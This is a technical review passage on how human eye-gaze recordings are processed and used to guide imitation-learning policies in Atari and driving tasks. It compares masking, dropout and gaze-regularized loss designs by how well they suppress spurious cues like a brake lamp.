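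The next step is to separate fixations from saccades. People see very little during a saccade, so gaze positions recorded then can mark things the driver didn't see. Biswas and colleagues used a standard classifier to separate slow eye movements from fast ones, and discarded the fast ones. The original DR(eye)VE maps included both saccades and blinks. When a driver's eyes dropped to the speedometer, the saccade added weight to a vertical strip of the image, including parts of the road she may never have looked at.

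When the demonstrator watches a screen, projecting gaze into the policy's camera only requires rescaling the coordinates. In DReyeVR each gaze point is already a position in the simulated world, so it can be projected into any camera. For glasses worn in a real car, Palazzi and colleagues matched distinctive points in the videos from the glasses and the car's camera, then computed a homography, a transformation that maps one flat view onto another. This works well enough for distant objects but misplaces glances inside the car. Nearly 3% of the fixations in DR(eye)VE landed on things like the speedometer, mirrors and passengers, and the original processing placed them on the road outside, which gave weight to whatever lay behind the object.

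Kotseruba and Tsotsos removed glances inside the car that were unrelated to the scene. They also moved gaze that fell outside the roof camera's view to the nearest edge of the image. This keeps the direction of a driver's look over her shoulder, but it also gives weight to anything at that edge, such as a parked car. After all their corrections, the 11 gaze prediction models they tested matched the gaze maps better on three of four measures. All 11 did worse on the fourth, which scores the prediction at the exact points where people looked, although Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that performance improved on every measure.

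### Width, fading and time

A gaze map usually starts with a Gaussian at each gaze point, a round spot whose weight falls off smoothly from the centre. Zhang and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of one visual degree. GABRIL uses much wider spots. Its standard deviation for driving images is 30 pixels, which is a little over four degrees if the image filled the monitor. For Atari it is 15, and the policy sees images of 84 × 84 pixels. If the 15 is measured in those pixels, the standard deviation is 18% of the image's width, so the spot also gives weight to most of what surrounds the object the player was looking at.

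GABRIL adds up spots from neighbouring frames as well as the current one. For frame i, the map is

ḡᵢ = Σ α^|j| · N([xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ], γ² β^(−2|j|) I), summed over j from −k to k

where (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ) is the gaze point j frames away. Negative j means the past and positive j the future. N is a Gaussian centred on that point, and the identity matrix I makes it round. The number γ is the standard deviation of the current frame's spot. Because α and β are both less than 1, a spot from further away in time has less weight and a larger spread. Finally, the software rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

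For Atari, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. Three frames away, the weight is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the standard deviation is 15 / 0.99³ ≈ 15.5. If N is a probability density, the wider Gaussian also has a lower peak, so the spot's centre reaches 0.343 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.32 of the current spot's height. The lower weight causes most of this drop. For driving, α = 0.8, so the weight falls more slowly, to 0.512 at three frames.

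Summing the spots gives more weight to places where the eyes stay. Suppose a player watches the ball for three frames, glances at an enemy in the current frame, and then watches the ball for three more. The ball gets a total of 2 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) ≈ 3.07 and the enemy gets 1, so after rescaling the enemy has about a third of the ball's weight. GABRIL therefore suppresses saccades without a classifier, but it also suppresses short glances that mattered, such as the glance at the enemy, if that is why the player fired. DR(eye)VE takes the maximum of the spots instead of their sum, over a window of 25 frames, or one second. Palazzi and colleagues show a case where this preserves two brief looks at traffic lights. The maximum also preserves saccades, which is why the uncorrected maps have trails.

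Banayeeanzade and colleagues include future gaze because people tend to look at objects that are about to matter, and the future samples are available because training happens after the recording. But some later glances are consequences of the action. For example, a driver may brake and then check her speed or her mirror. If a future sample adds that glance to the gaze map for the braking frame, an effect of braking looks like a reason for it. People also react with a delay, so the cause of an action was on the screen a few frames earlier, yet the formula gives past and future samples equal weight.

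Biswas and colleagues use only past gaze, from the previous 15 seconds. Their policy's data has two frames a second, so each map has at most 30 points, and they don't mention giving older points less weight. By contrast, in GABRIL's Atari setting a sample 12 frames away has a weight of 0.014, so gaze counts for about a second at most. A 15-second window suits a car waiting at a red light, because the map still includes a pedestrian the driver checked ten seconds ago. But at 30 km/h a car covers 125 metres in 15 seconds and passes many of the things the driver looked at, so the map includes much that no longer matters. Points also have fixed positions in the simulated world, so a point recorded on a cyclist stays behind when the cyclist rides on.

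A fifteen-second window can also include glances at billboards and shop fronts. A one-second window excludes most of them, but it could also leave out a speed limit sign that the driver read five seconds ago and is still obeying.

### Discarding and cleaning

Discarding distracted episodes should remove some glances at irrelevant things, but the episodes that Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded for poor play or collisions are likely to come from the hardest situations. If a driver hits a cyclist who comes from the side and the recording is discarded, the remaining gaze maps contain fewer cyclists from the side, even though such cyclists are a real cause of drivers' actions.

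Cleaning individual frames has a similar difficulty. Palazzi and colleagues asked annotators to examine the parts of DR(eye)VE where gaze strayed far from its usual place, about 20% of all frames, and to label those in which the driver was looking at something unrelated, such as an advertisement. *CoCAtt* (2021) points out that these labels depend on where the gaze fell, so they don't directly show the driver's state of mind. An annotator who deletes "irrelevant" looks is deciding in advance what causes the driver's actions, which is what the gaze data was meant to help identify.

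*CUEING* (2023) shows that some BDD-A gaze maps highlight sky or trees even after averaging over viewers. It therefore masks out every pixel outside the bounding boxes of objects that matter for driving. This would also remove a patch of ice or a faded lane marking if no box covers it.

### When a model predicts the gaze

Some policies take gaze as an input, but no human supplies it when the policy runs alone, so researchers train a second network to predict gaze from the image. A predictor can also fill in gaze for demonstrations recorded without it. GABRIL can instead skip its gaze penalty on frames that have no gaze, and Biswas and colleagues also tried generating gaze with rules. Although Atari-HEAD contains recorded gaze, Saran and colleagues used predicted maps even in training to keep the comparison between methods consistent.

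Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor per game on four consecutive frames, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They advise splitting the data before shuffling it, because neighbouring frames are so alike that a random split would put near copies of the training frames in the test set. Averaged over the games, the predictor scored a pixel that a player looked at higher than one that nobody looked at 97.1% of the time. That figure makes the predictor look better than it is, since most of the screen is far from anyone's gaze. The correlation between the predicted and recorded maps was 0.70 in Enduro and 0.45 in Ms. Pac-Man.

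Gaze predictors are weakest when the driver looks somewhere unusual. Xia and colleagues tested theirs on BDD-A and found a correlation of 0.59 over all frames, but 0.44 on frames where the viewers' gaze differed strongly from its average over the clip. Training more often on unusual frames had raised the second figure only from 0.41. People had looked at 48% of the pedestrians that the predictor marked, compared with the 33% expected from marking pedestrians at random. Xia and colleagues also warn that models trained on DR(eye)VE tend to just detect the vanishing point. Masking a policy's input with gaze maps from such a model could hide a child at the kerb.

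The predictor learns from the same kind of demonstrations as the policy, so both are likely to fail in states the demonstrators never visited. A predictor that sees images with a planted cue may also shift some weight onto the cue, whereas recorded gaze is unaffected by it. Running the predictor on the clean images avoids this, but someone has to know what the cue is and be able to remove it.

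## Giving the policy gaze as an input or a mask

The most direct way to use a gaze map is to multiply the image by it. If I is the image and G is the gaze map, with weights from 0 to 1, the policy receives

I′(x, y) = G(x, y) · I(x, y)

Nobody looks at the brake lamp, so G is 0 there and the lamp is black in I′ whether it is on or off. The policy therefore can't learn to use the lamp as a cue to brake. But the mask also blacks out a cyclist whom the driver was watching from the corner of her eye, so the policy can't learn to slow down for him either.

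Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (*ViSaRL*, 2024) tested masking on a simulated robot arm, which they trained on four tasks, such as opening a drawer, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) instead of imitation. Their maps came from people clicking on the parts of an image they thought relevant, not from an eye tracker. Averaged over the tasks, the policy succeeded 46% of the time with the plain colour image, 36% with the masked image and 5% with only the map. The mask lowered the success rate on every task, though on two of them the gap was small compared with the variation between training runs. Liang and colleagues suggest that masked images can look too alike for the network to tell apart.

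Four published designs avoid this loss by keeping some of the unmasked image. What they keep can include the spurious cue.

### Keeping the whole image beside the masked one

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, train two networks, one after the other. The first predicts a gaze map from the game screen. The second is the policy, which has two parallel pathways of convolutional layers (layers that slide small pattern detectors across an image). One pathway takes the current frame, and the other takes the frame multiplied by the predicted gaze map. The policy averages their outputs and uses the result to choose among 18 joystick actions:

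z = ½ [f₁(I) + f₂(G · I)]

They kept the raw pathway because players remember what they have looked at. A player who glanced at an enemy a moment ago still knows roughly where it is, but once her eyes move on, a mask would hide it.

Suppose someone prints the previous action in a corner of the screen where G is 0. The symbol contributes nothing to f₂ but reaches f₁ at full strength. Halving f₁ doesn't help, because the later layers can learn weights twice as large. AGIL trains the policy only to predict the player's action, so if the symbol predicts the action well, f₁ will probably learn to detect it. The masked pathway may still reduce the policy's reliance on the symbol somewhat, because it makes the ball or the enemy easier to learn from. The symbol adds less to a policy that already predicts well from the ball.

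Liang and colleagues got their best results from convolutional networks with a simpler arrangement, in which the map is a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. For a detector that looks at a single pixel, the first layer computes

u = w · I + vG + b

where w, v and b are learned numbers and I holds the pixel's three colours. The lamp's contribution, w · I, is the same whether G is 0 or 1, so the cue passes through. The network could learn to build its own mask. If v is large and b is about −v, then u is negative wherever G is 0, and the next step in the network sets negative values to zero. But training on demonstrations only pushes the weights that way if masking makes the actions easier to predict, and hiding a highly predictive lamp makes them harder to predict.

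The extra channel raised average success from 46% to 58%. Liang and colleagues also built a version with a transformer, a network that divides its input into patches. Before policy learning, they hid three quarters of the patches of the image and the map, and trained the network to reconstruct them from the rest. Adding the map raised this version's success from 48% to 65%. This version doesn't remove the cue either, because training the network to reconstruct the dashboard encourages it to encode whether the lamp is lit.

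### Switching the gaze map on and off

Some eye movements, such as saccades, reveal little about what the player is attending to. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani) therefore adds a gate that turns the gaze map on for some frames and off for others.

Their first network converts the last four frames into features, and then converts the features into a predicted gaze map. A second, small network takes the same features and outputs a number h. The gate is

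c = 1 if h > 0, and 0 otherwise

and c multiplies the gaze map, of which only roughly the highest tenth of values is used. The action layers then receive two things joined together: the features of the frames, and the features of the gated map.

The gate gives the policy the gaze map as extra information when open and leaves the policy close to plain behaviour cloning when closed. It never multiplies the image, so a symbol in the corner stays in the frame features either way. Thammineni and colleagues trained the layers that produce these features to predict gaze, and the action loss doesn't update them, so they may have no detector made for the symbol. But a convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere, so one that responds to the edges of an enemy will also respond to the edges of a printed digit. The symbol can also affect when the gate opens, since the gate uses the same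 features.

In Breakout, the gate stayed closed while the ball rose, when moving the paddle achieves nothing, and opened as the ball came down. It was open in about 37% of frames in Breakout and Asterix but only about 7% in Seaquest. This is a sensible way to decide when gaze is useful, but the gate doesn't limit what else the policy can use.

### Dropping features far from the gaze

Dropout is a standard training technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Usually every feature has the same chance of being dropped. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, make the chance depend on the gaze map. The probability of keeping the features at position (i, j) is

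K(i, j) = 1 − d(1 − G(i, j))

with d = 0.7. Features at the peak of the gaze map always survive, and features where nobody looked survive 30% of the time. At each position one random draw decides for all the channels. Chen and colleagues apply this after the first two convolutional layers of a driving network. When the policy drives, they drop nothing at random and multiply the features by K.

At run time, each of these two layers multiplies the lamp's signal by 0.3, which leaves about 9% of it (ignoring the constants that each layer adds). During training, the layers drop the lamp's features at random. If the lamp occupies four positions in the feature grid, at least one survives the first dropout layer in 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of frames, so a large cue is harder to suppress than a small one. Later layers can also learn larger weights to compensate for the weak signal. Dropout therefore makes the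 lamp a less reliable cue than the pedestrian, but doesn't remove it. The cyclist in the driver's peripheral vision also keeps about 9% of his signal, which is more than a hard mask would leave.

Chen and colleagues prefer this form of dropout to an extra input partly because an extra input needs new weights to process a map that is mostly zeros, while dropout adds none. They chose the d with the lowest steering error averaged over all their tracks, including the ones held out for testing, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. They tuned ordinary dropout the same way, so the comparison is still fair.

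### The first Atari results

For AGIL, three amateur players recorded 1,335 minutes of play across eight games, which advanced a frame only when the player pressed a key. Zhang and colleagues compared AGIL with a policy trained on the same data by plain behavioral cloning, and ran each for 100 episodes per game.

| Game | Actions predicted correctly, plain | Actions predicted correctly, AGIL | Score, plain | Score, AGIL | Change in score |
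|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81.5% | 86.2% | 1.6 | 19.9 | +1,143.8% |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 30.6 | +3.4% |
| Enduro | 60.6% | 61.9% | 239.8 | 295.7 | +23.3% |
| Riverraid | 72.5% | 72.5% | 2,419.7 | 3,338.5 | +38.0% |
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 61.6% | 252.2 | 788.9 | +212.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 70.6% | 1,069.9 | 1,755.1 | +64.0% |
| Centipede | 61.9% | 67.0% | 5,543.0 | 9,515.4 | +71.7% |
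| Venture | 46.7% | 53.3% | 363.0 | 468.0 | +28.9% |

The scores rose in all eight games. The percentage gain in Breakout is so large mainly because the plain policy scored almost nothing. For comparison, the best human score in the recordings was 508.

Zhang and colleagues explain part of the gain with an example from Seaquest, where the player's submarine faces two identical enemies. The player's gaze reveals which one she is going for, and without it the policy can't determine whether to move left or up. Recorded gaze does provide this information, but AGIL uses a gaze map predicted from the screen, which can't reveal which enemy this player chose unless something on the screen already indicates it.

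However, a predicted map can give the policy information about motion. The gaze network takes four frames and an estimate of the movement between them, while the policy takes only the current frame. One frame of Breakout doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, but the position of the predicted gaze might. Some of AGIL's gain could come from this information rather than from human judgement about what matters. Saran and colleagues gave the second pathway the plain image and found that some of the gain comes from the pathway itself.

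The size of the gain seems to depend on the data. In their later *Atari-HEAD* paper, Zhang and colleagues report a 115% increase in game performance from a learned gaze model. Using only 15 minutes of recordings per game from the same dataset, Saran and colleagues found that AGIL's average gain across 20 games was 10.1%.

Thammineni and colleagues used six of those games, trained on 15 of the 20 recordings for each, and ran every method 30 times. They also tested a gate that opens and closes at random.

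| Game | Behaviour cloning | AGIL | Random gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 246.7 | 410 | 408.3 | 608.3 |
| Breakout | 1.76 | 7.26 | 3.4 | 7.13 |
| Centipede | 528 | 12,099 | 7,086 | 13,023 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 265 | 1,008 | 542 | 1,258 |
| Phoenix | 4,461 | 3,503 | 4,019 | 4,905 |
| Seaquest | 104.0 | 232.7 | 230.7 | 304.6 |

The learned gate had the highest average score in five of the six games. It beat the random gate in all six, so the timing of the gate probably matters. The evidence that it beats AGIL is weaker. The paper reports p < 0.01 for the difference in Centipede, but its means and standard deviations (about 4,400 for both methods) give a t-statistic of about 0.8, which is far from significant.

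The comparison policies were also weak. Plain cloning scored 265 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 1,069.9 in the AGIL experiments, and AGIL scored 232.7 in Seaquest, compared with 788.9 in those experiments. The two sets of experiments used different recordings, which may explain some of the difference.

The gated policy predicted the players' actions less accurately than AGIL in four of the six games. One of these was Seaquest, where its accuracy was 37% against AGIL's 50.5%, but its game score was higher. Thammineni and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good. In Breakout, for example, the paddle can go anywhere while the ball rises, but any action that differs from the player's counts as an error.

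The original experiments on these designs did not test for causal confusion. The two Atari papers measured scores and accuracy, Chen and colleagues drove on unfamiliar tracks, and Liang and colleagues changed backgrounds and added distracting objects. A policy can improve on all of these tests and still base its actions on a symbol in the corner of the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added such a symbol in 2025 and compared three of the designs with behaviour cloning. On average, gaze-modulated dropout did 17.9% better, AGIL did 8.0% better and ViSaRL did 1.4% worse, roughly as expected from the paths information can take through each network.

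### Supplying gaze when the policy runs

All four designs need a predicted gaze map at every step, although ViSaRL's transformer is a partial exception. Chen and colleagues considered switching off their dropout at run time, as engineers do with ordinary dropout, but decided they couldn't because the gaze information is essential. When Liang and colleagues gave ViSaRL's transformer the map only in the reconstruction stage and not when running the policy, success was 57%, compared with 48% with no map at all and 65% with the map throughout.

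Predicted gaze is a little less helpful than recorded gaze, even on human recordings. *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks to Unseen Environments* (Liu, Chen et al., 2019) compared the two on tracks the policy had not seen. With gaze-modulated dropout, the average steering error was 4.00 degrees with recorded gaze and 4.27 with predicted gaze. Stacking the gaze-masked image with the original as input gave errors of 4.29 and 4.63. Without gaze the error was 5.58, so using predicted gaze lost about a sixth of the benefit of dropout and a quarter of the benefit of the extra input.

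A predictor can do much worse in unfamiliar places. On one of the unseen tracks in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the predicted maps had a correlation of 0.81 with the driver's real gaze, only slightly more than the 0.80 for a fixed blob in the centre of the image. The predictor was still clearly better on another measure, which penalises missing the places where the driver looked. A predictor can also do worse on people it wasn't trained on. AGIL's predictor had an average correlation of 0.478 with the gaze of the player it was trained on and 0.387 with that of other players.

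Once the policy's actions determine what it sees, these errors can compound. Suppose the car drifts towards the kerb, where no demonstrator drove. The gaze predictor was trained on thousands of images in which the driver looked down the middle of the road, so it predicts gaze there, and the mask or dropout weakens the policy's information about the kerb just when the policy needs it. Chen and colleagues devoted about 10% of the policy's training data to recoveries from drift. That helps the policy, but the gaze predictor would also need examples of where people look during a recovery.

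The gaze predictor can also reintroduce the spurious cue. Suppose drivers tend to look at the car in front when braking, and the dashboard lamp is visible in the predictor's training images. The predictor may learn to predict gaze on that car whenever the lamp is lit. A hard mask then hides the lamp, but the policy can still infer that it is on because the car in front is visible and the rest of the road is dark. Assumption 1, that gaze doesn't change with the spurious cues, may therefore fail for the predicted gaze even if it holds for the recorded gaze.

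A predictor also takes time to run. The one in ViSaRL initially needed 0.1 seconds per frame, the whole interval between frames for a camera that records ten a second. Liang and colleagues cut this to 0.01 seconds by removing two of its layers, with little visible loss of quality in the maps.

*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) raises another practical objection, that AGIL works in environments that can be paused. This limit seems to come from how Zhang and colleagues recorded their data, not from the network, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues later trained AGIL on games that ran continuously.

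Despite these drawbacks, robot researchers still use gaze at run time. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) describes a common model in which a policy uses the output of a separate gaze predictor. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) compares that arrangement with a single network that generates the gaze and the action together. The single network still predicts gaze from the camera image, so it can pick up the same cues.

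### Choosing between the designs

A hard mask is worth trying if people can do the task from the masked image alone. An engineer can check this by asking the demonstrators to play or drive with everything outside their predicted gaze blacked out. If the demonstrators start missing things, a policy given the same masked images will miss them too.

AGIL suits tasks where the important object is small and easily lost in a busy image, and where the player also has to remember things she looked at earlier. It needs enough demonstrations to train both pathways. AGIL is a poor choice when the suspected problem is a strongly predictive cue elsewhere in the image, because its raw pathway still receives that cue. The learned gate is a poor choice in that case too. It is most useful when gaze matters only at certain moments or the predicted maps are often misleading.

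ViSaRL's extra channel is the easiest to add to an existing convolutional network, and it doesn't require an eye tracker. Liang and colleagues labelled ten frames for each real-robot task. Someone who knows the task has to label them, because a predictor trained only on general images picked out the robot's arm and missed the drawer handle. The extra channel is better suited to policies that will later learn from reward, since trial and error can reveal that a cue doesn't work.

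Gaze-modulated dropout makes the most sense when the background contains many possible cues that nobody has listed, but some real causes are also in the periphery. The engineer can adjust d to control the suppression. With d = 0.3, an unlooked-at feature keeps about 49% of its strength after two layers, and with d = 0.9 it keeps about 1%, which is nearly a hard mask. But a higher d also makes the policy more dependent on the gaze predictor. If the policy has to work in places where nobody has recorded gaze, using gaze only during training is probably safer.

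## Using gaze as an extra training loss

A gaze-regularized policy takes the ordinary image as its input and needs no gaze map when it runs. Gaze affects it only through the training objective, which becomes

L = L_BC + λ · L_gaze

where L_BC is the usual behaviour cloning loss, L_gaze measures some disagreement between the network and the demonstrator's gaze, and λ sets how much that disagreement counts. The running policy therefore doesn't depend on a gaze predictor or its errors. But the brake lamp stays in the image, so the method only helps if the penalty makes the network stop using the lamp. The published penalties differ a good deal in how directly they discourage it.

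### Predicting the gaze as well as the action

GRIL (Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning), the method in *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, trains one network to predict both what the demonstrator does and where she looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe its gaze output as a pair of coordinates. With squared error for the gaze, an objective of this kind is

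L = (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ) + λ ‖ĝ(oᵢ) − gᵢ‖² ]

where gᵢ is the recorded gaze point and ĝ(oᵢ) is the predicted one. Both outputs depend on the same encoder, so the encoder has to represent the things people look at. If the driver looks at a pedestrian, the features must contain the pedestrian's position, and the layers that choose the action can then use it too. Plain cloning might never learn to detect the pedestrian, because the lamp already predicts most of the braking.

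However, this objective doesn't penalize the network for relying on the lamp. The encoder can represent both the pedestrian and the lamp, and the network can then predict gaze from the pedestrian but brake according to the lamp. The gaze term may even encourage the encoder to detect the lamp. Drivers who are braking tend to look at whatever they are braking for, so a lit lamp helps to predict where they are looking, even if nobody looks at the lamp itself. This correlation exists in the recordings even though switching the lamp on by hand wouldn't move anyone's gaze.

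A single point is also a poor target when people look at different things in similar scenes. If half the drivers at a junction look at a cyclist at x = 100 pixels and half look at a van at x = 220, the prediction with the lowest squared error is x = 160, where nobody looked.

### Matching the network's activity to the gaze map

The coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) of Saran and colleagues and the loss in GABRIL both act on the encoder's last convolutional layer, and neither needs a separate gaze output. This layer outputs a coarse grid with several numbers, called channels, in each cell. In CGL's behaviour cloning network, the grid is 21 × 21.

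Each method first reduces the channels in cell j to one number, fⱼ. CGL takes a weighted sum of them (a 1 × 1 convolution), and GABRIL takes the average of their absolute values. A softmax then turns the grid into an activation map:

pⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The values of p are all positive and add up to 1. To compare them with the gaze map g, CGL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

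CGL = Σⱼ gⱼ log(gⱼ / pⱼ)

(In practice there is also a tiny constant in the numerator and denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) GABRIL enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and takes the average squared difference:

L_GP = (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

Here φ(ψ(oᵢ)) is the enlarged activation map for image i, M is the number of pixels, and the double bars stand for the sum of squares over the pixels. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compare this loss to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the internal activity of a larger one. In GABRIL, human gaze takes the place of the larger network.

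### Four cells and a brake lamp

Suppose the encoder divides the image into four cells, with the traffic light in cell 1 and the brake lamp in cell 2. The driver looks only at cell 1, so g = (1, 0, 0, 0). The table gives both losses for three possible activation maps. The push on the lamp is how fast the loss rises as f₂, the activation in cell 2, rises. Training lowers f₂ in proportion to this push. The zeros in the activation maps stand for very small numbers, since a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

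| Activation map | CGL | Squared error | CGL's push on the lamp | Squared error's push on the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.69 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0) | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

CGL depends only on the share of activity at the traffic light, so the first two maps both have a loss of log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. GABRIL's squared error also depends on how the rest of the activity is distributed. It is (0.5² + 0.5²)/4 = 0.125 for the first map and (0.5² + 3 × (1/6)²)/4 ≈ 0.083 for the second, because the squares of three small values add up to less than the square of one large value with the same total. GABRIL therefore penalizes a network more for putting half its activity on the lamp than for spreading that half over three places, while CGL penalizes both equally.

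That seems to favour GABRIL, but training changes the network according to the slope of the loss. In the first row, both losses act to reduce the lamp's activity, and CGL's effect is four times as strong. A larger λ would make up for that difference, but not for the one in the last row, where the network has 99% of its activity on the lamp. There, CGL's effect is strongest, while that of squared error almost vanishes because the softmax barely responds to small changes when one cell dominates. GABRIL may therefore have trouble correcting a network already trained to rely on the lamp. A network that starts from random weights probably spreads its activity more evenly and is less likely to have this problem.

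### The cost of activity elsewhere

Saran and colleagues write that CGL doesn't penalize activity where the demonstrator didn't look. They intended this to allow for covert attention. A cell with gⱼ = 0 adds nothing to the sum, but its activity still changes the other terms through the softmax.

If f = (0, 0, 0, 0), then p₁ = 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the lamp's f₂ rises to 2 while the traffic light's cell stays at 0, p₁ falls to 1/(3 + e²) ≈ 0.10 and the loss rises to 2.34, although the only change was in a cell nobody looked at. This penalty helps against the lamp, but it would be just as large for a cyclist whom the driver was watching from the corner of her eye, so CGL doesn't protect real causes in the periphery as fully as Saran and colleagues intended.

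They also argue that making the network attend in proportion to the demonstrator's gaze would be more restrictive than CGL. But CGL is zero only when p equals g, so it trains the network toward those same proportions. If 80% of the gaze is on the traffic light and 20% on a pedestrian, equal activity on both gives a loss of 0.19, and only an 80/20 split gives a loss of zero.

As the formula is written, GABRIL's loss usually can't reach zero, because its gaze map has a peak of 1 and can cover many cells, while its activation map must add up to 1 over the whole grid. For example, if a gaze spot has a standard deviation of 15 pixels on an 84 × 84 image and the last layer has a 7 × 7 grid, the gaze map gives the central cell a weight of 1 and its four nearest neighbours about 0.73 each. The closest possible activation map has roughly 0.42 in the centre, 0.15 in each of those neighbours and zero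 everywhere else. The loss therefore pushes the network to concentrate its activity more tightly than the gaze map does, and so to respond less to objects near the gaze point. An engineer also can't tell from the remaining loss whether the network has learned to follow the gaze.

### Activity that the action layers can still use

CGL, GRIL and GABRIL all shape the encoder's features, but none of them limits how the later action layers use those features. Suppose the traffic light's feature has a size of 1 and the lamp's has a size of 0.05. If the action layers multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, the lamp contributes 0.5 to the decision and the traffic light only 0.1, even though the activation map looks almost ideal. Large weights take longer to learn, so the network is still less likely to rely on a faint lamp than a bright one.

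The gaze loss can be close to its minimum even when the lamp's feature is strong. A softmax depends only on the differences between cells, so f = (10, 5, 5, 5) produces the same activation map as f = (5, 0, 0, 0), with 98% of the activity on the traffic light. With GABRIL's average of absolute values, the lamp's cell can hold (10, 0) when the lamp is on and (0, 10) when it is off. The average is 5 in both cases, but the lamp's state is still fully available to the action layers.

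CGL's weighted sum can hide a cue in another way if the weights of the 1 × 1 convolution are trainable. Training can then give a near-zero weight to a channel that detects the lamp, so the lamp has almost no effect on the activation map, but the action layers still receive the full channel. GABRIL avoids this problem by averaging all channels equally.

Information can also move between cells, because each cell in a convolutional network's last layer responds to a patch of the image much larger than the cell itself. In the three-layer network most often used for Atari, the patch is 36 × 36 pixels of an 84 × 84 image, and in deeper driving networks it can cover most of the image. A cell over the traffic light could therefore encode the state of a lamp some distance away, and the activation map would still show activity only where the driver looked.

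An activation map that matches human gaze is weak evidence of how a policy makes decisions if the policy was trained to produce that map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present GABRIL's activation maps as a way to explain the policy's decisions while it drives. Saran and colleagues more cautiously note that CGL's activation maps only show that the layer behaves as it was trained to. They therefore also blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed, using networks that learn a reward function from ranked demonstrations. In Breakout, the network trained with CGL responded to the ball, where the human was looking, and the one trained without CGL didn't. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player's gaze map had two peaks, and the CGL network failed to respond to both. The CGL loss penalises a missing peak, but it is only one part of the training objective.

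### Blurring what the driver did and didn't look at

Biswas and colleagues use a penalty that compares the network's responses to altered copies of the same image. One copy, x⁺, is blurred everywhere except where the driver looked. The other, x⁻, is blurred only where she looked. With x for the original image and h for the network's internal features, the triplet loss is

L_triplet = max( ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖ − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖ + m, 0 )

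where m is a margin. To reduce the loss, the network must make blurring the background change its features less than blurring the traffic light does, by at least m.

Suppose a policy relies on the lamp. Blurring the background, including the lamp, moves the policy's features by 0.7, while blurring the traffic light moves them by 0.2. With m = 0.5, the loss is 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0. Training can lower the loss by making the features less sensitive to the lamp or more sensitive to the traffic light.

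This loss is closer to the definition of a robust policy than the activation-map losses, because it measures the effect of changing part of the image. If the features were identical for x and x⁺, every layer that depends only on those features would produce the same action for both. No cell would contain the difference between the images, so a large weight in the action layers couldn't recover it. The second distance in the formula also penalizes an encoder that gives every image the same features, since both distances would then be zero and the loss would be m.

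But the loss only requires a difference between the two responses. In the example, if training leaves the lamp's distance at 0.7 and raises the traffic light's to 1.2, the loss is zero and the policy is as sensitive to the lamp as before. The network can also reduce the loss by enlarging all its features, which doesn't change which region matters more. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is 0.2, and doubling every feature makes them 0.6 and 1.2, which brings the loss to zero.

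Blurring doesn't remove a cue perfectly. A blurred red lamp may still leave a reddish patch on the dashboard, so a policy that uses the patch could pass the test. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that blurring also makes the copies unlike normal images. The network might satisfy the loss by learning to detect a blurred patch near the centre of the view, without learning anything about the colour of the light. They suggest deleting objects nobody looked at rather than blurring them, which would represent their absence more directly.

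They evaluated the result by computing saliency with the blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues, using the same blur settings as in training. A better match between saliency and gaze therefore partly measures how well the network learned the training task. The driving scores are more independent evidence.

Unlike CGL, the triplet loss doesn't need a convolutional layer. This is a practical advantage because some driving policies receive a list of objects, such as vehicles and parts of the route, instead of an image. Biswas and colleagues point out that their method could work with these policies by hiding the objects that the driver did or didn't look at, although they didn't test this.

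### Training cost

During training, CGL, GRIL and GABRIL need one pass through the encoder for each image, plus a small calculation. The triplet loss needs three passes, for the original and the two copies, so encoding takes roughly three times as much computation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL trains much faster than the triplet method for this reason. None of the four methods adds a gaze calculation when the policy runs, and GRIL's gaze output can be removed.

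Choosing the weight λ may take more computation than any of this, because each value requires training another policy. Saran and colleagues tried seven weights for behaviour cloning. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight policies for each of their final Atari results, to average out differences between training runs. Testing seven weights with eight policies each would require training 56 policies for one game.

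### Choosing the weight

The right λ depends heavily on the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for it and used 10 in Atari and 0.0001 in CARLA, a factor of 100,000 apart. Part of the gap is probably due to the different action losses. In Atari, the cross-entropy is about 2.9 when the policy considers all 18 joystick actions equally likely, whereas in CARLA a steering error of 0.05 gives a squared error of only 0.0025.

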